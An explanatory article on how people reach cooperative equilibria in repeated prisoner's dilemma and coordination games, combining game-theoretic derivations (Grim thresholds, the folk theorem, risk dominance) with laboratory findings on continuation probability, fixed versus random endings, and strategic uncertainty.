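# How people find cooperative equilibria: evidence from repeated games and coordination experiments

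## Repeated games, coordination games and the problem of many equilibria

In a repeated game, the same people face the same choice again and again, and each can base today's choice on what happened before. Economists, psychologists and biologists use repeated games to study cooperation between parties who would both gain from it, but who would each do better in the short run by leaving the other to cooperate alone. Two firms that could both keep prices high are in this position, and so are two users of one fishing ground. Using game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, researchers have shown that lasting cooperation can be in everyone's interest, but so can a lasting refusal to cooperate and many patterns in between. They have therefore turned to experiments in which people play such games for money.

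### The prisoner's dilemma

Most of these experiments use the prisoner's dilemma. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) traces it to Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the RAND Corporation, who in early 1950 persuaded two colleagues to play it a hundred times in a row. The mathematician Albert Tucker later supplied the story of two arrested accomplices, each of whom a prosecutor tempts to confess at the other's expense. Without the story, the game is a table of four payoffs. Two players choose at the same moment whether to cooperate (C) or defect (D), and each earns:

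| | Partner plays C | Partner plays D |
|---|---|---|
| **Own move C** | R, the reward | S, the sucker's payoff |
| **Own move D** | T, the temptation | P, the punishment |

The payoffs satisfy T > R > P > S. Defecting earns more whatever the partner does, because T > R if the partner cooperates and P > S if the partner defects. Yet both players earn more when both cooperate (R each) than when both defect (P each). Researchers usually also require 2R > T + S, so that two players cannot earn more by taking turns exploiting each other than by cooperating every round.

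Four numbers are awkward to compare across experiments. Dal Bó and Fréchette (2016), in *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, a survey that pools the data of 15 earlier papers, reduce them to two. Subtract P from every payoff and divide by R − P. Mutual cooperation is then worth 1 and mutual defection 0, and what remains is

g = (T − R)/(R − P), the extra gain from defecting on a cooperator, and

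ℓ = (P − S)/(R − P), the loss from cooperating with a defector.

The temptation payoff becomes 1 + g and the sucker's payoff becomes −ℓ. This rescaling is harmless only if people respond to the relative sizes of payoffs and ignore their absolute level. Dal Bó and Fréchette found that neither the scale nor the added constant had a significant effect on cooperation in the stages of play they examined. Rossetti and Hilbe (2023), in *Direct reciprocity among humans*, caution that people dislike losses, so they may behave differently when some payoffs are negative than in a mathematically equivalent game where all payoffs are positive.

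### Repetition, and how a laboratory produces it

Selfish players defect if the game is played only once. In theory, they also defect in every round if the number of rounds is fixed and known. Both defect in the last round because there are no later rounds for their choices to affect. Since they will defect in the last round whatever happens before it, they have no reason to cooperate in the second-to-last round either. The same reasoning applies to each earlier round, back to the first. Game theorists call this backward induction.

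It needs a known last round. John Nash pointed this out in comments that Flood printed as a footnote to his 1952 report: a game that might always go on is a different object, and one can model it by giving it a fixed chance of ending after each round. The chance that another round follows is the continuation probability, δ. Play reaches the second round with probability δ, the third with probability δ², and so on, so the expected number of rounds is

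1 + δ + δ² + … = 1/(1 − δ).

A supergame is one whole repeated game against the same partner. The "shadow of the future" is the influence that its possible later rounds have on what a player does now.

Alvin Roth and Keith Murnighan brought indefinitely repeated games into the laboratory in 1978 with a rule now known as random termination. In Dal Bó's *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future* (2005), a participant randomly chosen as monitor rolled a four-sided die in public after each round to determine whether the game continued. If the probability of continuing, δ, is 1/2, a supergame lasts two rounds on average, and if δ is 3/4, it lasts four. The actual averages were 1.91 and 3.73. Nobody met the same partner in two supergames, and Dal Bó arranged the pairings so that a player's choices could not influence that player's later partners through a chain of other people.

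A player who cares about expected earnings, and is paid the sum over all rounds, should treat a game that continues with probability δ after each round like an endless game in which each round counts δ times as much as the one before. *Payment schemes in random-termination experimental games* shows that this equivalence also holds when players are paid only for the last round, but that paying for one round drawn at random leads them to put more weight on the present. This is because a late round can count only if the game gets that far, and even then it is one of many rounds that could be drawn.

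When Dal Bó asked subjects how long a supergame would last, their average guesses were 1.96 rounds for δ = 1/2 and 3.81 for δ = 3/4, close to the averages of 2 and 4 that the die would produce. But Reinhard Selten and colleagues have argued that everyone knows an experiment cannot go on forever, so the promised δ is never fully credible. Dal Bó and Fréchette partly concede this, and advise putting more weight on comparisons between a lower and a higher δ than on the exact value of either. Their advice applies to every threshold calculated below.

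Random termination remains the usual method. In *Playing Against the Machine* (2026), which covers human and AI partners, participants played seven supergames with δ = 0.80, an expected five rounds each. *Reasonably reasoning AI agents can avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (2026) describes its set-up for AI agents as the standard laboratory approach, but guarantees 200 rounds before applying a continuation probability of 0.75. The expected length is therefore 203 rounds instead of four, so an agent in round 1 has far more future payoff at stake than 0.75 suggests. Fréchette and Yuksel (2016), in *Infinitely Repeated Games in the Laboratory*, note that when guaranteed rounds are played without discounting, the situation changes as the end of the guarantee approaches, which can introduce different equilibria in some games.

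### Strategies

A strategy in a repeated game specifies a move for every round, given anything that might have happened before. There are infinitely many strategies, but this literature mostly uses five simple ones. The last column shows each one's moves against a partner who plays C D C D C C.

| Strategy | Rule | Moves |
|---|---|---|
| Always Defect | Defect in every round | D D D D D D |
| Always Cooperate | Cooperate in every round | C C C C C C |
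| Grim | Cooperate until any defection, then defect forever | C C D D D D |
| Tit-for-Tat | Cooperate first, then copy the partner's last move | C C D C D C |
| Win-stay-lose-shift | Cooperate first; afterwards cooperate if both made the same move last round, otherwise defect | C C D D C C |

The conditional strategies differ most in how they respond to a mistake. Suppose two players use the same strategy and one defects by accident in round 2. If both use Grim, cooperation ends permanently. If both use Tit-for-Tat, each copies the other's last move, so they take turns defecting indefinitely unless there is a second accident. If both use win-stay-lose-shift, both defect in round 3 and, because they made the same move, return to cooperation in round 4. Without mistakes, two Grim players cooperate in every round, just as two unconditional cooperators do, so it is hard to infer players' strategies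 from their behaviour alone.

### What counts as an equilibrium

A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, such that no player could gain by changing only their own. Two players who both use Always Defect are in Nash equilibrium at any δ, because a player who cooperates alone gets S instead of the larger payoff P. Two players who cooperate unconditionally are never in Nash equilibrium, because either could gain by defecting while the other kept cooperating. A cooperative equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium whose strategies lead to mutual cooperation.

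A Nash equilibrium can depend on an empty threat, meaning a punishment that deters defection but that the punisher would not want to carry out when the time came. Subgame-perfect equilibrium rules out such threats by requiring the strategies to form a Nash equilibrium from every point the game could reach, including points that nobody expects to reach.

Tit-for-Tat fails the stricter test. In Dal Bó's first payoff table, T = 100, R = 65, P = 35 and S = 10. If δ = 3/4 and one of two Tit-for-Tat players has just defected, the other is supposed to retaliate. The two would then take turns defecting, and the retaliating player would earn 100 points now, 10 in the next round, then 100 again, for an expected total of about 246. If she cooperated instead, she would restore mutual cooperation and expect 65 × 4 = 260, so she would rather not carry out her threat. Grim passes the test, provided δ is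 high enough to sustain cooperation. After a defection both players defect forever, and since each expects the other to do so, neither has a reason to stop.

### When Grim can sustain cooperation

How high must δ be? Work in normalised payoffs and suppose the partner plays Grim.

1. A player who cooperates throughout earns 1 in every round. The expected total is 1 + δ + δ² + … = 1/(1 − δ).
2. A player who defects now earns 1 + g at once. The partner defects from then on, so the best the player can do is to defect as well and earn 0 in each later round. The total is 1 + g.
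3. Cooperating is at least as good if 1/(1 − δ) ≥ 1 + g.
4. Multiplying by 1 − δ gives 1 ≥ (1 + g)(1 − δ), which rearranges to

δ ≥ g/(1 + g).

Delaying the defection does not change the comparison, because as long as both players have cooperated, the chance of continuing is the same as it was at the start. No other strategy can sustain cooperation at a lower δ than Grim, because no punishment is harsher than permanent defection. In the original payoffs, the condition is δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P). Biologists often use a version of the dilemma in which a player who cooperates loses c and gives the partner b, and the condition simplifies to δ ≥ c/b.

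Dal Bó used two payoff tables that look much alike and fall on different sides of this line when δ = 1/2.

| | First table | Second table |
|---|---|---|
| R, T, P, S | 65, 100, 35, 10 | 75, 100, 45, 10 |
| g | 35/30 ≈ 1.17 | 25/30 ≈ 0.83 |
| ℓ | 25/30 ≈ 0.83 | 35/30 ≈ 1.17 |
| Threshold g/(1 + g) | 35/65 ≈ 0.54 | 25/55 ≈ 0.45 |
| δ = 1/2: cooperate / defect against Grim | 130 / 135 points | 150 / 145 points |
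| δ = 3/4: cooperate / defect against Grim | 260 / 205 points | 300 / 235 points |

At δ = 1/2 the difference is only five expected points in one direction or the other, or 2.5 cents at 200 points to the dollar. Such a small difference makes this a demanding test of the theory, and the players' behaviour still differed between the tables in the predicted direction.

In the first table, players cannot sustain steady cooperation at δ = 1/2, but they can sustain taking turns, with one cooperating while the other defects. The player who cooperates first expects 10 + 50 + 2.5 + 12.5 + … = 80 points, against 70 from mutual defection. In the second table, alternation is still worth 80 to that player, but she would refuse it because mutual defection is worth 90.

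The condition does not include ℓ, the loss from cooperating with a defector, because the derivation assumes that the partner plays Grim. A real player can't be sure of that, and so has good reason to care how large ℓ is.

### The folk theorem

Above the threshold, cooperation can be an equilibrium, but it is not the only one, and the number of other equilibria grows very large as δ rises. The folk theorem describes this result. It got its name because game theorists knew it in the 1950s, before anyone had published it. *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information* (Fudenberg and Maskin, 1986) gives the exact statement. If some pattern of moves could produce a combination of average payoffs in which each player gets more than the worst the others can force on them, then some Nash equilibrium of the repeated game yields exactly those averages, provided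 the players value the future enough. With two players, the same holds for subgame-perfect equilibrium.

A player in the prisoner's dilemma can always defect, so the lowest payoff a partner can force on them is P. The proof is then nearly the same as the argument for Grim, with a different pattern replacing steady cooperation. The players follow the pattern until one of them departs from it, after which both defect forever. James Friedman had already shown that this threat works for any outcome that every player prefers to an equilibrium of the single round.

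The pattern need not be fair or sensible. In Dal Bó's first table, if one player cooperates in every round and the other defects in every third, they average about 47 and 77 points respectively, both more than the 35 from mutual defection. This is an equilibrium once δ is about 0.82 or more, since the exploited player puts up with it to avoid mutual defection. Defecting in every fourth round instead, or swapping the roles, also gives an equilibrium at a high enough δ, and Always Defect is an equilibrium too.

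The theory rules out sustained mutual cooperation between selfish players when δ is below the threshold. Above it, nearly any outcome can be an equilibrium, so an observer who knew the payoffs and δ exactly still could not predict what two people would do. Rossetti and Hilbe call the equilibrium approach "surprisingly inconclusive" here, and Dal Bó and Fréchette quote the economist Jean Tirole's complaint about an "embarrassment of riches". To get round this, economists have often assumed that players settle on an equilibrium that is as good as possible for them, for instance when modelling firms that collude on prices. This assumption is a guess about human behaviour that the theorem does not support.

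### From dilemma to coordination

In *The Stag Hunt*, Skyrms (2001) takes a prisoner's dilemma with T = 4, R = 3, P = 2 and S = 1, sets the continuation probability at 0.6, and allows only two strategies, Always Defect and a trigger strategy that amounts to Grim. Two Grim players each expect 3/(1 − 0.6) = 7.5. Grim against Always Defect earns 1 in the first round and 2 in each later round, for an expected total of 4. The other two payoffs are calculated the same way.

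| Own strategy | Partner plays Grim | Partner plays Always Defect |
|---|---|---|
| **Grim** | 7.5 | 4 |
| **Always Defect** | 7 | 5 |

This is no longer a dilemma. Against Grim the best reply is Grim, and against Always Defect it is Always Defect. Both pairs are equilibria, and both players prefer the first. Games of this shape take their name from Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a deer only if all keep to their posts, while any of them can catch a hare alone. A common version has these payoffs, with the row player's first:

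| Stag hunt | Stag | Hare |
|---|---|---|
| **Stag** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **Hare** | 3, 0 | 3, 3 |

A hunter who trusts the other goes for the stag, while one who has doubts takes the hare, which is safe. In Skyrms's repeated game, Always Defect is likewise the cautious choice, with a worst case of 5 against 4 for Grim. In his account, repetition turns a problem of temptation into one of trust, but doesn't solve the problem of cooperation. With these payoffs, this change happens only if δ is at least 0.5; below that, the repeated game is still a prisoner's dilemma.

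Reducing the repeated game to two strategies is a simplification, and Fréchette and Yuksel tested how closely people's behavior fits it. In one of their designs, participants played four rounds of a prisoner's dilemma and then made a single choice that replaced all further rounds, from a table whose payoffs represented Grim and Always Defect. In theory, this preserves the incentives of the infinitely repeated game if those two strategies sum up what could follow. But as participants gained experience, their choice in the table stopped depending on how the earlier rounds had gone, and they played those rounds much as people play a game with a known end. The stag hunt represents the players' stakes well, but it leaves out the round-by-round reward and punishment through which they might reach cooperation.

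Two other coordination games isolate difficulties that the stag hunt does not have. In pure coordination the players want only to match, like drivers choosing a side of the road, and do not care on what:

| Pure coordination | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Left** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Right** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

Neither equilibrium is better or safer than the other, so the payoffs give no help at all. In the battle of the sexes, traditionally a couple who want to spend the evening together but disagree about where, both would rather match than not, and each has a favourite:

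| Battle of the sexes | Concert | Match |
|---|---|---|
| **Concert** | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Match** | 0, 0 | 1, 2 |

A repeated dilemma can also contain this conflict. When two players of Dal Bó's first game take turns defecting at δ = 1/2, the one who defects first expects 140 points and the other 80. Both do better than the 70 they would each get from constant defection, but each would prefer to defect first. A high δ also allows many patterns that serve both players about equally well, as in pure coordination, and players who follow different ones may end up punishing each other.

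So two people in a long prisoner's dilemma have to settle on the same equilibrium out of many, usually without communicating, and the best one for both may also be the riskiest to try for. Which equilibrium do they reach, and how?

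## Whether people cooperate more when the future matters

Theory does not guarantee that people will cooperate more when a game is more likely to continue, because mutual defection is an equilibrium at any δ, the probability of another round. The first experiments to vary δ did not settle the question. In Roth and Murnighan's 1978 study, 121 people played at δ = 0.105, 0.5 and 0.895, and the share who cooperated in the first round rose from 19 to 30 to 36 percent. This is a modest increase, given that the expected length of the game grew from 1.1 rounds to 9.5. In *Expecting Continued Play in Prisoner's Dilemma Games* (Murnighan and Roth 1983), which used twelve payoff tables and 252 people, the share rose from 18 to 37 percent and then fell to 29 as δ increased. Roth later called the results "equivocal".

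Both studies had features that could have hidden a larger effect. Subjects played against the experimenters, who followed Tit-for-Tat or Grim, rather than against other subjects. The experimenters also gave a prize to the best player instead of paying in proportion to points, and Dal Bó objects that this meant one subject could win only if others lost. Finally, each subject played only one supergame per treatment. Dal Bó and Fréchette consider this lack of practice the main reason the early studies found so little.

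Other early work was no more encouraging. Thomas Palfrey and Howard Rosenthal wrote in 1994 that repetition led to more cooperation, "but not by much". In their experiment, the rate of contribution to a public good rose from 29 percent in a one-off game to 40 percent in a game that continued with probability 0.9.

### Dice against fixed endings

Dal Bó designed his experiment to remove these faults. Between November 2001 and April 2002, 390 UCLA undergraduates played against each other for money, earning an average of $18.94 for about an hour. In half of the sessions, a die roll after each round decided whether the game continued, with a continuation probability δ of 0, 1/2 or 3/4. In the other half, games had announced lengths of one, two or four rounds, matching the expected lengths of the games ended by the die. Each subject played all three treatments of one kind, die-ended or fixed-length,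 with up to ten paid supergames in each. Half of the sessions ran the treatments in ascending order of expected length and half in descending order.

He paired players so that defection could not spread from partner to partner and eventually come back to the player who started it. Otherwise, even players in his one-round games would have had a reason to consider the future.

Subjects cooperated in about 9 percent of choices at δ = 0, 27 percent at δ = 1/2 and 37 percent at δ = 3/4. These figures exclude the first three supergames of each treatment, when subjects were still learning the game. At δ = 0, where each game lasted one round, cooperation fell from 26 percent in the first supergame to 5 percent by the tenth.

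But a higher δ also makes games longer on average, and people might cooperate more in longer games even when they know which round is last. The fixed-length sessions test this. The table gives the percentage who cooperated in each of the first four rounds.

| Game | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Die, δ = 1/2 | 31 | 26 | 20 | 13 |
| Fixed, two rounds | 13 | 7 | – | – |
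| Die, δ = 3/4 | 46 | 41 | 39 | 35 |
| Fixed, four rounds | 35 | 22 | 19 | 11 |

In round 1 of the two longer games, players could expect the same number of rounds on average, yet 46 percent cooperated when they didn't know which round would be the last and 35 percent cooperated when they did. By round 4 the figures were 35 and 11 percent, the latter about the same as in Dal Bó's one-round games. So players cooperated less when no rounds could follow, and they seem to have anticipated this from the start. The length of the game clearly had some effect as well, since the cooperation rate in the first round of the four-round game was more than three times the rate in one-round games. Selfish players who reason backwards from the end should cooperate no more in the four-round game than in a one-round game.

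Dal Bó's most demanding comparison keeps the probability of another round, δ, at 1/2 and changes only the payoffs. At that probability, mutual cooperation is an equilibrium in his second payoff table but not in his first. Both players cooperated in 19 percent of rounds with the second table and 3 percent with the first. Game length can't explain the difference, because δ was the same for both tables. The second table's players weren't more cooperative in general either, since mutual cooperation in one-round games was rarer with that table (0.3 percent against 3 percent).

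At δ = 3/4, where both tables support cooperation, the gap shrank to five percentage points (26 against 21 percent). This fits a threshold better than a gradual response to temptation, which could also explain the larger gap because the second table offers a defector 25 extra points instead of 35. Two payoff tables are too few to settle the point, though.

The theory did worse on taking turns, which only the first table supports at δ = 1/2. One player cooperated and the other defected in 29 percent of rounds with the first table and 26 percent with the second, a difference that could easily be chance. Dal Bó also measured alternation directly with an index,

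K = (CD) + (DC) − |(CD) − (DC)|,

where (CD) and (DC) are the percentages of rounds in a supergame in which only the first or only the second player cooperated. If two players do nothing but take turns, K is 100. If the same player is exploited every time, K is 0. The average was 12.9 with the first table and 7.3 with the second, which is in the predicted direction but low in both. A screen at the front of the room showed a new random number every ten seconds, which players could have used to decide whose turn it was, and they ignored it. Dal Bó suggests that people who cannot talk find it hard to coordinate on turns, and that it takes more strategic sophistication to see that alternation is an equilibrium in one game and not the other.

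The order of the treatments also had a large effect. At δ = 1/2, subjects who had just played one-round games cooperated in 15 percent of choices, compared with 38 percent for those who had just played at δ = 3/4. This difference was more than twice the average effect of raising δ from 1/2 to 3/4. Cooperation evidently depends on both the continuation probability and what people have recently come to expect of each other.

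### The pooled data

Dal Bó ran one experiment at one university. Dal Bó and Fréchette pooled data from 15 papers, covering 157,170 choices by 2,415 subjects in 32 treatments, each with a different combination of δ, g and ℓ. They included only prisoner's dilemmas with a constant, known δ, in which each pair stayed together for the whole supergame and saw each other's moves. For subjects who went through several treatments, they kept only the first, so that earlier treatments could not affect the results. Papers by one or both of them supplied 73 percent of the subjects, but the main results also hold in other researchers' data.

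For a given supergame, they estimated how the share of players who cooperate in round 1 depends on the three parameters. The fitted share in the first supergame is

Φ(0.09 − 0.20g − 0.14ℓ + 0.44δ),

and in the fifteenth it is

Φ(−0.71 − 0.39g − 0.36ℓ + 2.19δ).

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns any number into a share between 0 and 1. The weight on δ is five times as large in the fifteenth supergame as in the first. Dal Bó and Fréchette then put in the payoffs from Roth and Murnighan's 1978 study, g = ℓ = 0.5, to see what that study might have found if its subjects had had more practice.

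| First-round cooperation (%) | δ = 0.105 | δ = 0.5 | δ = 0.895 | Rise from lowest to highest δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roth and Murnighan, observed | 19 | 30 | 36 | 17 points |
| Fitted, supergame 1 | 49 | 55 | 62 | 14 points |
| Fitted, supergame 7 | 30 | 49 | 69 | 39 points |
| Fitted, supergame 15 | 20 | 50 | 81 | 61 points |

With inexperienced players, the modern data show nearly the same weak effect of δ as the old study. The effect grows with experience because cooperation falls at the low δ and rises at the high one, while barely changing at δ = 0.5. The estimate for the seventh supergame is more reliable than the one for the fifteenth. All 32 treatments lasted at least seven supergames, but fewer than half of the subjects were still playing by the fifteenth, and they came from a different mix of treatments. The figures for δ = 0.105 are interpolations, because none of the pooled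 experiments used a δ between 0 and 0.5. However, the fall at the low δ and the rise at the high one are visible from the first few supergames, and the effect of δ also appears in how often both players cooperate in the last round of a supergame.

Dal Bó and Fréchette also sorted the treatments by whether δ was high enough for mutual cooperation to be an equilibrium. In the first supergame, 51 percent of players cooperated in round 1 when cooperation was an equilibrium, compared with 34 percent when it was not. By the seventh, the figures were 49 and 14 percent. Players had learned to cooperate less when cooperation could not be sustained, but about half still defected in round 1 even when it could.

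### Does the end have to be unknown?

The high first-round cooperation in Dal Bó's four-round games is consistent with earlier evidence. In *End Behavior in Sequences of Finite Prisoner's Dilemma Supergames* (Selten and Stoecker, 1986), 35 people played 25 supergames of exactly ten rounds each. Experienced players typically cooperated until shortly before the end, although backward induction implies that selfish players should defect from the start.

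A common explanation is that people cannot reason back through many rounds, which would make length itself a cause of cooperation. Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel (2017), in *Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, proposed a different one. In a longer game, players who establish cooperation enjoy it for more rounds, but a player who cooperates first and stops after being cheated still loses only one round's worth. Suppose a game lasts H rounds and the partner plays either Grim, with probability p, or Always Defect. In normalised payoffs, Grim earns H against Grim and −ℓ against Always Defect, while Always Defect earns 1 + g against Grim and 0 against itself. Grim is then the better choice of the two if

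pH − (1 − p)ℓ ≥ p(1 + g), or p ≥ ℓ/(H − 1 + ℓ − g).

The right-hand side is how confident a player must be that the partner will cooperate before cooperating becomes the better choice. (The calculation leaves out the strategy of cooperating until the last round and then defecting, which would do better than Grim.) Embrey and colleagues chose two payoff tables so that eight rounds with the less favourable table require the same confidence as four rounds with the more favourable one. If people cooperate in long games because they cannot reason back from the end, the eight-round game should still produce more cooperation. Students at New York University played 20 or 30 supergames of one type, and the table shows their choices from the sixteenth supergame on.

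| Payoffs and length | Confidence needed | Cooperation in round 1 | Cooperation in last round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfavourable, 4 rounds | 100% | 20% | 3% |
| Unfavourable, 8 rounds | 41% | 57% | 4% |
| Favourable, 4 rounds | 41% | 45% | 4% |
| Favourable, 8 rounds | 19% | 88% | 3% |

In the first fifteen supergames, the two games that required equal confidence both had first-round cooperation of 49 percent. A gap of 12 points appeared later but was not statistically significant, though three sessions of each type may have been too few to detect a moderate effect of the number of rounds. Across the whole table, first-round cooperation tracks the confidence needed much more closely than the number of rounds.

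People don't need an open-ended game to start cooperating, since 88 percent did so in a game they knew would end after eight rounds. But a known end reliably destroys cooperation in the final round, and with experience, the breakdown spreads to earlier rounds. In the favourable eight-round game, among pairs that got past round 1, the most common point of breakdown came about one round earlier for every ten supergames played. The process is slow. When Embrey and colleagues simulated 1,000 supergames with a learning model fitted to each subject, first-round cooperation in this game was still above 80 percent, although declining. When a die roll can end the game after any round, there is no known final round where this breakdown can begin.

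In a public goods game, each member of a group decides how much money to put into a common fund that benefits everyone. Experiments consistently find that contributions fall more steeply when players know which round is last, but results differ on whether a random end raises average contributions. In *An experimental study of finitely and infinitely repeated linear public goods games*, Lugovskyy, Puzzello and colleagues (2017) had groups of two or four play 15 supergames, which either lasted five rounds or continued after each round with probability 0.8. Across all treatments and rounds, contributions were no higher with the random end, but they fell more steeply from first round to last when players knew the end.

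Anderson, Hicks and Turscak (2024), in *Cooperation in public goods experiments with random and finite stopping rules*, also found that students cooperated more on average when the game ended at random than when its length was fixed. They put 180 students into groups of four and gave each student five tokens per round. A token was worth $1 to a student who kept it, or 50 cents to every member of the group if the student invested it. For some groups, the game continued after each round with probability 5/6, for an expected six rounds. Others played exactly six rounds or exactly eleven. In the first three rounds, students invested similar amounts in all three games, averaging between 2.5 and 2.8 tokens. In the last three, they invested an average of 2.7 tokens in the game with the random end, 1.9 in the six-round game and 1.0 in the eleven-round game. The longest game ended with the least cooperation,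 which suggests that length alone does not make people cooperate more. Over all rounds, students invested an average of 2.7 tokens with a random end and 2.1 with a fixed one.

Anderson and colleagues point out that Lugovskyy and colleagues also saw higher contributions with a random end in the four-person treatment most similar to Anderson's, so the two studies conflict less than their main results imply. Neither shows the higher first-round cooperation that Dal Bó found. One plausible reason is that a player in a group cannot punish a free rider without also hurting the members who contributed, which makes the threat of retaliation weaker than it is between two people. Practice does not explain the disagreement, because subjects played 15 supergames in the Lugovskyy study and only one in the Anderson study.

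### Do players misjudge the odds?

Dal Bó found more cooperation in die-ended games than in fixed games, and mistaken expectations that die-ended games would last longer can't explain the difference. Of the subjects he asked to guess the length, 93 percent named the correct expected length or a shorter one, and expecting a shorter game should reduce cooperation. Murnighan and Roth had also asked their subjects how likely at least two more rounds were, and the answers rose strongly with δ.

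However, some people use the odds of another round better than others. In Anderson and colleagues' random-end games, average investment fell from 2.7 tokens in round 4 to 1.8 in round 5 and later recovered. Anderson and colleagues suspect that players thought the end was near because the expected length was six rounds, although the chance of stopping was still one in six. Only six groups were still playing by then, so the dip may be noise.

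Duffy, Hopkins and Kornienko (2021), in *Facing the Grim Truth*, used programmed opponents, as Roth and Murnighan had, and gave subjects a cognitive reflection test, which measures whether people check an intuitive but wrong answer. Subjects with higher scores responded more strongly to δ. Among those with lower scores, self-reported patience predicted cooperation, although patience should make no difference when rounds are only minutes apart. The average effect of δ therefore combines strong responses from some people with very weak responses from others.

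### Self-interest or kindness

People might also cooperate because they like to return a favour. Someone with this motive could cooperate even in a one-round game, but only if they expect the other person to cooperate too, and they may well expect defection when there is no future. Their cooperation would then rise and fall with δ, just like that of a selfish player who fears retaliation. Choices in an ordinary repeated game don't reveal which of the two a player is.

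*Revisiting strategic versus non-strategic cooperation* (Reuben and Suetens, 2011) separated the two kinds of cooperation by letting players decide differently for the last round. In the main treatment, 30 pairs played a prisoner's dilemma with δ = 0.6 in which one player moved first. In every round, before knowing whether the game would continue, each player submitted one choice in case it did and another in case it did not. The second mover also gave separate answers for a first mover who cooperated and one who defected. Second movers therefore did not have to guess what their partner would do, and any who repaid cooperation only if more rounds followed must have done so for the sake of those rounds.

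| Second mover's plan | If the game continues | If this is the last round | Share of plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unconditional defection | Defect | Defect | 44% |
| Reputation building | Copy the first mover | Defect | 33% |
| Strong reciprocity | Copy the first mover | Copy the first mover | 6% |
| Unconditional cooperation | Cooperate | Cooperate | 5% |
| Other | – | – | 13% |

Reputation building accounted for 57 percent of second movers' cooperative actions, unconditional cooperation for 17 percent and strong reciprocity for 14 percent. Many first movers apparently anticipated this. Their most common plan, 42 percent of the total, was to cooperate if the game continued and defect if it did not. Overall, cooperation was 33 percentage points lower in last rounds than in earlier ones. Reuben and Suetens attribute about 19 of these points to first movers who expected second movers to defect,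 14 to second movers who had been cooperating for strategic reasons, and less than one to second movers who were responding to a first mover's defection.

Asking people to plan for a last round might itself give them the idea of cheating in it. Reuben and Suetens therefore ran two control treatments, one with ordinary play throughout, and found no significant differences in behaviour, though each control had only 30 pairs. All subjects played a single supergame, which lasted 2.7 rounds on average, so the shares describe beginners. Reuben and Suetens expect the strategic share to rise with practice. They also cite Anna Dreber, Drew Fudenberg and David Rand, who found that people who used cooperative strategies in indefinitely repeated games were no more generous when dividing money with a stranger.

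Kindness may still matter through its effect on selfish players. Reuben and Suetens set T = 33, R = 22, P = 15 and S = 10, so Grim could sustain cooperation only if δ were at least 11/18, or about 0.61. At 0.6, players who know each other to be selfish should all defect. But suppose a fraction α of first movers keep cooperating, even in a last round, as long as the second mover cooperated in the round before, and that the other first movers are selfish but cooperate while more rounds may follow. A selfish second mover then does at least as well by building a reputation as by always defecting if

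α ≥ [T − R − δ(T − P)] / [(1 − δ)(T − P)] = 0.2/7.2 ≈ 2.8 percent.

About 6 percent of second movers' plans were strongly reciprocal, which was more than enough if first movers were similar. In the experiment itself, a second mover could expect almost the same payoff from building a reputation (48.0 points) as from always defecting (48.1 points).

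## When people choose the cooperative equilibrium: risk and strategic uncertainty

In the seventh supergame of the pooled data, 49 percent of players cooperated in round 1 when mutual cooperation was an equilibrium, but the rate varied widely across treatments. It was 86 percent with δ = 0.875 and g = ℓ = 1/3, while almost no one cooperated with δ = 0.75, g = 1 and ℓ = 8, even though Grim can sustain cooperation with those payoffs whenever δ is at least 0.5. Dal Bó and Fréchette conclude that economists should not assume, as they often do, that players will cooperate whenever an equilibrium allows it.

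The two treatments differ most in ℓ, the loss from cooperating with a defector. The equilibrium condition leaves ℓ out because it assumes the other player uses Grim, but a player who faces a stranger doesn't know the stranger's strategy and risks losing ℓ by cooperating. Game theorists call this strategic uncertainty. It seems to affect experienced players strongly. In the estimates for the fifteenth supergame, a one-unit rise in ℓ reduces cooperation almost as much as a one-unit rise in g.

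### How sure a player has to be

Suppose, as in Skyrms's version of the repeated game, that there are only two strategies, Grim and Always Defect. In normalised payoffs, a player expects:

| Own strategy | Partner plays Grim | Partner plays Always Defect |
|---|---|---|
| **Grim** | 1/(1 − δ) | −ℓ |
| **Always Defect** | 1 + g | 0 |

A Grim player who meets Always Defect loses ℓ in the first round, and then both players defect and earn 0. Let p be the probability that the partner plays Grim.

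1. Grim is at least as good as Always Defect if p/(1 − δ) − (1 − p)ℓ ≥ p(1 + g).
2. Multiplying by 1 − δ and collecting the terms in p gives p[1 − (1 − δ)(1 + g − ℓ)] ≥ (1 − δ)ℓ.
3. Cooperating therefore pays if

p ≥ (1 − δ)ℓ / [1 − (1 − δ)(1 + g − ℓ)].

The right-hand side is the size of the basin of attraction of Always Defect, or SizeBAD. The basin is the range of beliefs, from p = 0 up to this value, for which Always Defect is the better choice. If δ is below g/(1 + g), Always Defect is better even when the other player is certain to play Grim, and SizeBAD is defined as 1. The same formula applies to the fixed-length games in Embrey and colleagues' experiment, except that the expected number of rounds, 1/(1 − δ), replaces the known number H.

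Risk dominance depends on a single belief. A strategy is risk dominant if it is the best reply to a partner who is equally likely to play either of the two strategies. Setting p = 1/2 in step 1 and doubling both sides gives 1/(1 − δ) − ℓ ≥ 1 + g, which rearranges to

δ ≥ (g + ℓ)/(1 + g + ℓ).

This is the equilibrium threshold with g + ℓ in place of g, so it is always higher. Cooperation is risk dominant when SizeBAD is below 1/2. John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten introduced risk dominance in 1988 as a way to choose between equilibria, and Matthias Blonski and Giancarlo Spagnolo later applied it to the repeated prisoner's dilemma.

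In Dal Bó's second payoff table, g is 5/6 and ℓ is 7/6. Cooperation is an equilibrium once δ reaches about 0.45, but it is risk dominant only from δ = 2/3. The calculation is easier to follow in points:

| Expected points, Dal Bó's second table | δ = 1/2 | δ = 3/4 |
|---|---|---|
| Grim / Always Defect, if the partner plays Grim | 150 / 145 | 300 / 235 |
| Gain from choosing Grim | 5 | 65 |
| Grim / Always Defect, if the partner plays Always Defect | 55 / 90 | 145 / 180 |
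| Loss from choosing Grim | 35 | 35 |
| SizeBAD = loss/(gain + loss) | 35/40 = 87.5% | 35/100 = 35% |

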